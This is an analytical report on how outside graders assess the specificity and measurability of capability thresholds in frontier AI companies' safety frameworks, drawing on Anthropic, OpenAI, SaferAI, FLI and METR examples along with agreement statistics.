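# Specific and measurable thresholds as a criterion for grading frontier AI safety frameworks

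## What is a capability threshold, and what does it take to make one specific?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which the company promises either to strengthen its safeguards before going further or to halt. People outside the companies now grade the frameworks, and they have to judge, among other things, how precisely a company has stated both the ability and its promised response.

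### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks. Six of the original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on that list.

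*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) is the nearest thing to a common standard for thresholds. The companies that signed it agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to assess whether a model has breached them, and to explain how they chose them. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold. A closing note says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the signatories did not specify whether the company or an outsider should be able to do this.

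Two legal texts have since addressed thresholds, and METR quotes the relevant clauses of both. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds, but the clause does not require the thresholds to be measurable. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to define risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

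Outsiders grade the frameworks because the companies write them, run the tests and decide whether a model has passed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, to judge whether its planned response is adequate, or to tell whether it has kept its word.

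### From a threat to a decision

In a framework built on thresholds, the company commits to a series of steps. It describes how a model could help cause a catastrophe, works out what the model would have to be able to do, tests for that ability, decides what result counts as crossing the threshold, puts a stated safeguard in place, and then proceeds or stops. If any step is left unspecified, the decision depends on the company's judgment at the time, even if the other steps are exact.

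The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is exact in some parts and has gaps in others. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, but it addressed every step in making a threshold specific, at least in part. The threshold is also fairly typical. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says the published biosafety thresholds are mostly slight variations on one question: does the model significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources?

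Anthropic argued that a model that could walk a science graduate through weapon-making might "greatly increase the number of actors" who could do such damage, and the company saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve to match. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which also covers older versions, specifies that the worry was large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model. This was thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round the safeguards) than through theft of the model.

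Anthropic called the threshold CBRN-3 and defined it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. An appendix compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding, up to a year, and no specialized expertise at the start. Anthropic therefore specified the person, the time and the baseline, but not how much funding the person has or how much more they must achieve with the model before its help counts as significant.

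Anthropic also worded the threshold inconsistently. The main text refers to people who create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the appendix refers to obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. A model that helped a novice produce a finished weapon but not use it would cross the threshold under the appendix's wording, but arguably not under the main text's.

Anthropic acknowledged some of this in footnotes. In one, it called the comparison with 2023 "hard to make in practice". In another, it said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and mentioned a confidential list of CBRN capabilities that would trigger stronger measures, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. So a more specific version of the threshold may well have existed, but a grader working from public documents could not see it.

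Version 2.2 is most exact about the screening step that begins testing. A model needs a full assessment if it is "notably more capable" than the last model that received one. Anthropic defined this as either a fourfold gain in Effective Compute on automated tests (an improvement equal to that from four times the training compute) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The full assessment consists of a map of the threats, the tests themselves, elicitation (trying to bring out a model's full ability, here using versions without safety training), and an informal forecast of how much results might improve before the next round.

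No test for CBRN-3 is named, although Anthropic did run tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, measuring how well it automated work on acquiring pathogens, and using a public benchmark called LAB-Bench. The company had decided in 2024 to stop specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one.

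A policy that names no test cannot set a passing score, so Anthropic relied on the burden of proof instead. It had to show that a model was "sufficiently below" the threshold, and if it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed it. Such a finding, together with the evidence for it, is called a rule-out. The advantage of requiring one is that a lack of evidence counts against the company. OpenAI reasoned the same way in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a coming model. But a rule-out is only as strict as the evidence it requires. Anthropic required a "compelling case" and "strong evidence", and left the final determination to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

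A model that crosses the CBRN-3 threshold needs the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has one standard for security and one for deployment. For security, Anthropic listed which attackers it did and did not aim to stop, and expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees working on security and related tasks. For deployment, it required red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. The red-teaming requirement does not specify the hours of testing, the testers' level of access or the line between pass and fail, as a footnote makes clear.

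If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if security was the problem, delete the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. It would also pause training on any other model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. These commitments are firm except for two qualifications in footnotes. The Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive settles any unintended ambiguity, and the company might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

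### Capabilities, risks and tests

CBRN-3 sets a limit on what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold sets a limit on harm, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a company's models contribute to an attack with more than a hundred deaths (illustrative figures). The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and as current best practice, while leaving room for thresholds based on likelihood or severity. A company can test for a capability without estimating how many people would misuse it, which makes the proxy convenient but only loosely tied to risk.

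The label a company uses does not reliably show which kind of threshold it has adopted. Meta uses the term "risk thresholds" but defines its high and moderate ones by uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with a stated baseline. Google DeepMind combines the two kinds in a threshold at which uplift produces additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, and the definition gives no figure for either. California's law quantifies severity (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

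Specificity also differs from operationalization. Specificity is how far the wording of a commitment narrows what would count as meeting or breaking it. Operationalization ties the commitment to a procedure and a result that determine whether it has been met. The phrase "notably more capable" is vague, but Anthropic operationalized it in two short clauses, and the six-month clause can be checked from dates alone.

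Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research has the opposite problem. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In Anthropic's example, models normally gain a factor of 9 in a year (3 from more compute times 3 from better algorithms), so a doubled rate would produce two years' progress in one, a factor of 81 (9 × 9). This definition is very detailed but names no test, and the company conceded in July 2026 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing, in which Anthropic based the finding on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had "observed from current models". The word "expect" allows this, which leaves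 outsiders with no test result to check.

A commitment can specify a test and a number that don't track the danger they are meant to measure, which is a problem of validity rather than precision. xAI's criterion for releasing a model is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal benchmark. This criterion is specific and measurable, but it measures how often the model refuses, not what it could help someone do if they got past the refusals. Thresholds based on training compute have a similar weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes them as relatively easy to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk.

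### Four kinds of imprecision

Undefined words are the most visible kind of vagueness. The threshold definitions that METR collected for biological and chemical weapons are fairly exact about who receives a model's help but much less exact about how much help is too much.

| Company | Who receives help | How much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CBRN-3, version 2.2) | People with basic science or engineering backgrounds | "significantly" | Online resources of 2023 |
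| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A baseline without generative AI |
| Microsoft (High, for known threats) | A medium-skilled actor | "meaningful uplift" | Not stated in the definition |
| Amazon (Critical) | A person who is not a subject expert | "material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools |

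Discretionary language leaves the company free not to act. xAI, for instance, describes its framework as an outline of thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". Discretion to do more than the rules require, however, does not weaken them. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer "may in their discretion" order a full assessment when the rules do not require one.

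Deferred specification is a promise to define a threshold or safeguard later. Anthropic set a threshold above CBRN-3, called CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a state weapons program. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it would describe in a future update. It set no threshold for cyberattacks and promised further study. A deferral is less worrying when it has a deadline. Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it, and the coding company Magic promised to develop detailed tests before deploying its frontier models. xAI plans to add further thresholds but gives no date, so it is hard to see what would count as failing to do so.

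The remaining kind of baseline changes with competitors' releases. Amazon measures uplift against whatever else is publicly available. If a competitor's released model counts as an available tool, each such release shrinks the uplift that Amazon's next model can provide, and an equally dangerous model may no longer cross the threshold. OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline avoid this problem, but testers can no longer easily recreate the conditions of those years. Competitors' actions can also change a developer's response to a threshold without changing the threshold itself, as in Anthropic's footnote about lowering its safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if other developers release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards.

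### How common thresholds are, and which versions are in force

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and only seven addressed elicitation. The paper lists Naver as having conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA as having conditions for halting development, though neither has a capability threshold that would trigger them.

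The count includes any company with thresholds, regardless of how precise they are. The nine include G42, an Emirati company whose initial list covers the point at which a model "could facilitate biological security threats", and Magic, which calls its capability levels illustrative. Microsoft is also included, though it deliberately chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the science of assessment is young.

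Some of these texts have since changed. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, lists version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, as current. That version's closest equivalent to CBRN-3 keeps the words "significantly help" and the undergraduate degree, but it drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic also now says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

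Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, still applies. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach when it published a separate governance framework to meet new legal requirements, and in August it cited the *Preparedness Framework* again in a warning about cyber capabilities. For the other ten companies, METR's list gives the versions as of December 2025, including Google DeepMind's version 3.0. Any of those may have changed in the year since.

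## How do existing rubrics give credit for precise thresholds?

METR's count of frameworks with capability thresholds gives a loose threshold as much weight as an exact one. Anyone writing a rubric has to decide how much credit each wording deserves. Two proposals from 2024 set out criteria for this but scored no companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) then scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which takes its structure for judging frameworks from SaferAI.

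### Precision as part of clear writing

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. Graders give each a letter from A to F, guided by 21 indicators. None of the criteria or indicators deals with thresholds alone. A vague threshold mostly loses marks under transparency, which has three indicators. The first, clarity, is whether the wording is understandable, precise, concise and consistent. The second, comprehensiveness, is whether the framework leaves out anything important, such as the pass/fail criteria for model tests. Ideally, an outsider could carry out the framework from the description alone. The third, rationales, is whether the framework includes reasons for design choices, such as why certain safeguards are enough for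 a given level of capability.

The replication standard is demanding enough that Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold would fail it, because version 2.2 of the company's policy named no test. The clarity indicator is harder to apply to thresholds because its parts can conflict. A threshold that specifies the attacker's budget, time and tools will be longer and more technical than "meaningful uplift", but text scores higher on clarity if it is short and avoids technical terms. Graders also give a single letter grade for transparency as a whole, because scoring all 21 indicators would often take too long. A framework that gives no pass marks for its tests could therefore regain some of the lost credit with readable prose and good explanations.

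Titus (2024) proposes nine criteria in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. The third is that a framework should define capability levels and risk thresholds clearly, and quantify the thresholds "robustly enough to hold developers accountable to their commitments". Another is that companies should state their acceptable level of risk in terms of likelihood and severity.

Titus found the thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks under-specified. OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" and Anthropic's to a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Titus thought reasonable people would disagree about what either phrase covers. But Titus warned against too much quantification while the science is young, since companies might tick boxes that soon go out of date instead of using their judgment. The criteria have no scale, so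 they don't specify how much credit a partly quantified threshold should get.

### SaferAI's scale and weights

Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks and excluded model cards and research papers, reasoning that a framework is a standing commitment, while a model card may describe something a company did once. They used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic has issued five versions since.

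There are seven possible scores. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions a subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment with few details, and 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps. It gets 75% if only minor gaps remain, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the two ends because the scorers thought telling absence from minimal presence took more precision than separating the middle grades.

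The study lowers a framework's score for discretionary language, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The reason is that a framework is supposed to let outsiders examine a company's plans before the danger arrives. The study sets no fixed deduction and makes no exception for discretion to do more than the framework requires, such as Anthropic's clause on extra assessments. On some criteria, a company can offset loose wording by submitting to outside audits.

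SaferAI groups its 65 criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Thresholds belong to risk analysis and evaluation. Under this dimension, a company should first state its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept. It should then choose key risk indicators (KRIs), which are measurable stand-ins for the level of risk, such as a score on a capability test. Each KRI is paired with a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, the company must meet the matching KCI threshold or stop.

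Setting the tolerance accounts for 35% of this dimension's score, and putting it into operation accounts for 65%. The table gives each criterion's weight within its immediate group and its approximate share of a company's total score, calculated by multiplying the weights at every level.

| Criterion | What full marks require | Weight in its group | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1.1 | A stated tolerance for every risk, which may be a described scenario | 33% | 2.3% |
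| 2.1.1.2 | A probability for each tolerance | 33% | 2.3% |
| 2.1.1.3 | Severity and probability both in numbers, multiplied together | 33% | 2.3% |
| 2.1.2.1 | Public input into the tolerance, and regulators' input under stated conditions | 50% | 0.9% |
| 2.1.2.2 | Reasons for accepting more risk than industries such as aviation do | 50% | 0.9% |
| 2.2.1.1 | A qualitative KRI threshold for every risk, precise enough to give a clear signal | 45% | 2.2% |
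| 2.2.1.2 | A quantitative KRI threshold for every risk | 45% | 2.2% |
| 2.2.1.3 | KRIs that track the outside world, such as the use of AI in successful cyberattacks | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2.2.2.1.1 and 2.2.2.1.2 | A security standard for every KRI threshold, in words and in numbers | 50% each | 0.9% each |
| 2.2.2.2.1 and 2.2.2.2.2 | A standard for safeguards against misuse, in words and in numbers | 50% each | 0.9% each |
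| 2.2.2.3 | A standard for showing that an advanced model will not cause harm by its own actions | 30% | 1.5% |
| 2.2.3 | An argument, with a stated confidence level, that each KRI–KCI pair keeps risk below the tolerance | 20% | 3.3% |
| 2.2.4 | A commitment to pause until safeguards meet the standard | 20% | 3.3% |

Five of these criteria require numbers (2.1.1.2, 2.1.1.3, 2.2.1.2, 2.2.2.1.2 and 2.2.2.2.2). Together they make up about 8.6% of the total score, so a framework with no figures in its tolerances or thresholds could in principle still score above 90%. A numerical standard for misuse safeguards carries almost the same weight as "tone from the top", a governance criterion that gives credit for language showing a company's commitment to managing risk.

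No company comes close to such a score. Risk analysis and evaluation is the weakest of the four dimensions, with scores in the appendix ranging from 5% for Cohere to 30% for Meta. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods it calls for may not exist yet.

### Scoring a number

The criterion for quantitative KRIs (2.2.1.2) most directly tests whether a threshold contains a number. For full marks, a framework needs at least one numerical threshold for every risk it covers. Each must be a proxy that the company can measure before deployment, not the risk tolerance itself. A company can earn some credit for naming a benchmark before choosing a passing score because, under the study's rubric, measurable indicators are preferable to vague ones as long as both rest on an analysis of how harm could occur.

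None of the twelve companies scores above 25% on this criterion. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic score 25%; G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI score 10%; and Meta, NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere score 0%.

The study singles out OpenAI for its threshold on AI self-improvement. A model reaches the threshold if it brings about "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up this pace for several months. If such a step took 20 weeks in 2024, the model would have to produce one every four weeks.

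The fraction is exact, but someone at OpenAI would have to decide which improvements count as generational, what progress in 2024 was equivalent, and how many months "several" means. They also couldn't confirm that the pace had lasted for months until those months had passed, and the criterion requires something a company can measure before deployment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has a similar weakness. A quarter of the marks therefore seems about right for OpenAI, particularly since its threshold for biological and chemical weapons still depends on what counts as "meaningful" assistance.

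Amazon's identical score is harder to explain. Its thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks refer to "material uplift", but the study's summary of Amazon notes that the company gives no figure for how much uplift is material. The same summary lists the phrase as a strength because it shows "an awareness that risk thresholds should ideally be quantitative". If that is why Amazon scored 25%, an undefined term received as much credit as a stated fraction. Meta scored 0% in the appendix, even though the study's summary of Meta praises it for having more clearly quantitative thresholds than other companies.

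Under the matching criterion for qualitative KRIs, a threshold should be precise enough to give a clear signal and should map onto the company's tests, so that less depends on discretion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta score highest, at 50%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to the companies' tiers of thresholds, such as High and Critical, which trigger different responses. Google DeepMind gets 25% because it mostly has a single level for each risk. Tiers help match safeguards to danger, but they don't make the boundary of any one tier easier to locate.

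The smallest of the three KRI criteria gives companies credit for monitoring conditions outside their models, such as whether attackers are becoming more capable. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, for considering information such as its own progress in speeding up AI research. Meta gets 25% for recognizing that cost may become less of an obstacle to misuse. The criterion addresses a weakness of fixed thresholds, since the same model can become more dangerous as the tools around it improve, but it carries only 0.5% of the total.

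Even the larger KRI criteria have little effect on a company's overall result. OpenAI's score of 25% for quantitative KRIs adds about half a point out of 100 to its total, and a perfect score would add roughly another 1.6 points. The study aims partly to encourage improvement through reputation, but such a small gain is a weak incentive to do some of the hardest work in writing a framework.

### What counts as a risk tolerance?

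SaferAI wants companies to state how much risk they will accept. If a company doesn't, outsiders can only infer this from the safeguards it chooses, which makes the decision hard to examine. A stated tolerance also lets outsiders see whether the company later relaxes its standards.

The criterion for a qualitative tolerance (2.1.1.1) produces one of the widest gaps between leading companies. Meta scores 75%, the highest of the twelve, and Google DeepMind scores 10%. Meta earned its score by listing the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each of its risk domains, such as widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations through large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind associates its thresholds with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". It also sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues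 goals its developers did not intend, because it regards its thresholds there as exploratory.

Readers of Meta's framework therefore know much more about which events the company is trying to prevent. But it's debatable whether a list of events is a risk tolerance, because the list doesn't state what probability of each outcome Meta would accept or how much damage counts as "widespread".

Two companies with lower scores, both at 50%, specify the size of the harm more exactly. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The study criticizes xAI for setting no risk tolerance for loss of control. A company can therefore score higher on this criterion by describing harms loosely for every risk than by giving exact figures for only some.

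The two neighboring criteria also require probabilities. One requires severity multiplied by probability, and all twelve companies score 0% on it. The study's example of a fully quantitative tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage, and no company has stated anything similar. The other criterion is easier because it accepts a described scenario with a probability attached. OpenAI, Meta and Magic score 10% on it, and the other nine score 0%. Meta gets its 10% for hoping that its framework will encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. That is hardly a commitment, but the scale allows 10% for showing awareness of a concept.

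These zeros lower every company's average. Meta scores 22% for risk tolerance as a whole, and Google DeepMind scores 4%. Meta's 65-point lead on the qualitative criterion amounts to about 1.5 points in the final total under the printed weights.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's four dimensions as the four indicators of its safety-framework domain, one of six domains in its index. The indicator for thresholds measures whether companies turn "abstract risk tolerances into concrete, measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses". The institute argues that setting these thresholds in advance prevents a company from improvising its response under pressure.

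The institute's grading method is very different from SaferAI's. Seven outside experts divide the domains by expertise, and each gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain. Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters, and the institute averages their grades. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to June 3, some of it from SaferAI. It also showed the panel the European Union's requirement for measurable thresholds as background, not as a grading standard.

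The panel therefore does not grade thresholds separately. If its reviewers gave the four indicators equal weight, thresholds would account for about 4% of a company's overall grade (a quarter of one sixth), compared with 25% for the corresponding dimension in SaferAI's study.

In its written comments, the index finds that thresholds are "rarely quantitative", as in earlier editions, and that the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

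The index's domain grades are a poor guide to how explicit a company is about the harms it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind gets a C and Meta a C-, although the index's evidence suggests that Meta is still more explicit. Meta's April 2026 framework describes eight outcomes across cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Google DeepMind's latest version separates severe harm from significant but less severe harm without describing either in detail.

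xAI gets a D, despite putting numbers on severity. That is only one step above the D- of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework and so have no thresholds to grade. Reviewers gave those two some credit for having dedicated safety teams. They criticized xAI because its framework names nobody with clear authority to make decisions, which in their view leaves its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Both judgments are reasonable, but they concern other matters than how precisely a company has worded its thresholds.

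### Would two graders agree?

Ideally, a rubric that rewards measurable thresholds should itself produce consistent scores. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung concede that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may reach different results, especially in the middle of the scale. They consider this partly a strength, since it may be hard to specify exactly what a good framework contains. For surveys, they recommend asking more than 20 experts if possible and suggest reporting how much the grades varied. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers see an average but can't tell whether the panel agreed.

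SaferAI's scores are easier to check. Each criterion has a list of things to look for, and the scorers published over 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. But the scorers mostly had to use judgment to turn each list into a score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially" addressed (25%) and "moderately" addressed (50%) is not always clear. Only a few criteria include a cut-off. One caps the score at 50% unless the company has shown in advance that its security measures are sufficient.

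One researcher first scored all the threshold criteria. Two others reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The study's account of this process gives no statistic for agreement between scorers. The procedure could hardly have produced a meaningful one, because the reviewers started from existing scores instead of scoring independently.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In one table, OpenAI leads on risk analysis and evaluation with 28% and Meta has 27%. In the appendix, Meta leads with 30% and OpenAI has 25%, and the printed weights reproduce both totals. The appendix also contains errors. It gives Naver a combined score of 15% for KRIs, although the three component scores are 10%, 0% and 0%.

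A more substantive problem is xAI's score of 0% for setting a measurable standard for misuse safeguards, such as a refusal rate above 99%. The study concludes that no company sets one, but xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions before release, which looks like exactly such a standard. The scorers may have discounted it because xAI doesn't connect it to a capability threshold, but 0% is supposed to mean that a framework never mentions the subject. Given discrepancies like these, it would be unwise to read much into a difference of two or three points between companies.

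SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses, and G42 comes third overall. The threshold scores show little sign of favoritism. G42 gets 7% for risk tolerance and 10% for quantitative KRIs, and the study's summary of G42 says that its tolerance and thresholds both lack precision. The connection may matter more in governance, where G42 does best, because a company advised by its grader can learn which commitments earn marks.

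Even perfectly consistent scores would not show whether a threshold is set at the right level. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. For example, they say a company could score well on KRIs after setting thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model before deployment. Their scale's wording obscures this, because its upper steps refer to thorough, mature and exemplary "implementation". When SaferAI released an earlier round of the ratings, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said that 100% meant a company had implemented its mitigation measures in an exemplary way. The scorers had read only the companies' frameworks, which can't show how well the measures were implemented.

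## What tests show whether a threshold is measurable?

SaferAI's scorers mostly had to decide for themselves whether a threshold was precise enough. Government guidance, two of the rubrics and a 2026 proposal for common industry thresholds contain more definite standards, each of which a grader can turn into a test. The tests check different things, so a threshold can pass one and fail another.

### Do separate evaluators reach the same verdict?

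The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests, as one of its voluntary practices, that companies define thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. According to the guidance, companies could then plan their responses in advance, and outsiders could check whether a threshold had been met.

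To run this test, a grader gives several evaluators the same threshold and the same results, and asks each one separately whether the model has crossed it. Because they all have the same information, any disagreement must come from how they read the threshold or weigh the evidence.

A stricter version instead gives evaluators the same model access, budget, tools and deadline, and requires each to produce their own evidence. Suppose a threshold is set at 70% on a named benchmark. It passes the government's version because everyone who sees a score of 74% will agree that the model has crossed it. Only the stricter version would reveal that two teams working separately might get 62% and 74% from the same model because one allowed it more attempts.

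Neither version detects an error that all the evaluators share. People with similar training may also agree on a meaning that the company never wrote down, which makes a vague threshold look more precise than it is. Recruiting evaluators from different organizations helps.

### Scoring the agreement

The simplest score is the percentage of models on which two evaluators agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

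κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the share of cases on which the evaluators agree. E is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned "crossed" verdicts at random, at their own overall rate. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Suppose evaluators A and B each judge the same twenty models against a vaguely worded threshold (all the figures here are invented).

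| | B: crossed | B: not crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crossed | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| A: not crossed | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The two evaluators agree on 15 of the 20 models, so P is 0.75. A says "crossed" for 8 models and B for 7, so by chance they would both say "crossed" 14% of the time (0.40 × 0.35) and both say "not crossed" 39% of the time (0.60 × 0.65). E is therefore 0.53, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.47, or about 0.47. Although the evaluators agree on 75% of the models, they achieve less than half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

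The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much wider when few models are near the threshold. Suppose evaluator A flags two of the twenty models as dangerous and evaluator B flags a different one. They still agree on 17 models, or 85%, but all 17 are models that neither evaluator flagged. Chance alone would produce 86% agreement, so kappa is about −0.07. A grader should therefore choose models close to the threshold, on both sides of it, and avoid adding models that obviously fall short.

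Twenty models is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.47 is roughly 0.06 to 0.87, which is too wide to rank two companies' thresholds. The written reasons for each disagreement may be more useful than the score, since they show which word caused it.

Agreement between graders on a framework's mark doesn't show that its thresholds are measurable. Two graders could agree that a threshold deserves 25% because evaluators can't agree on which models have crossed it.

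### Could an outsider use the framework?

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* sets the standard that third parties should be able to carry out a framework independently. It compares this to replication in science, where a paper must describe its methods in enough detail for other scientists to repeat the study. To apply this standard, a grader could give the text and a model to a competent team that has no contact with the company. The team would work through every step from the threat to the decision and write down each point at which it has to guess. This list would show more clearly than a single grade which tests, pass marks and testing budgets are missing.

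This test penalizes companies that have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's confidential list of CBRN capabilities would count as a gap, even though publishing it might help an attacker. The rubric suggests one way around this, an audit by experts who sign confidentiality agreements and see non-public material. A framework might fail on its public text but pass with the confidential annex, and a grader could report both results.

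*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that outsiders can't predict companies' decisions or tell whether companies have kept their commitments, which suggests two more tests. To test prediction, a grader could invent several sets of test results, ask outsiders what the company would do in each case, and compare their answers with the company's own. Wrong predictions could result from vague thresholds, discretionary language or unclear authority, and the test doesn't show which. Correct predictions can also mislead, because if a company treats every new model as having crossed the threshold, outsiders can predict its decisions without knowing where the threshold lies.

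A grader can check afterwards whether a company kept its commitments, marking each as kept, broken or impossible to tell from the record. The share in the last category is a fair measure of how vague the framework is. Some commitments are easy to check. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card (the document that normally reports them), so Stelling and colleagues could record that it had not followed through. Thresholds are harder to check because a company that wrongly places a model below the line may leave no visible evidence of the mistake.

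This test now has some legal weight. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If nobody can tell whether a company has broken a commitment, it is hard to see how a regulator could prove that it had.

### Does the threshold name the evidence?

To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, an auditor needs to know which records to ask for. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders struggle to verify this because companies often rely on private, internal tests. They propose minimum thresholds for the whole industry, each with a shared measurement procedure and a list of the evidence an audit would require.

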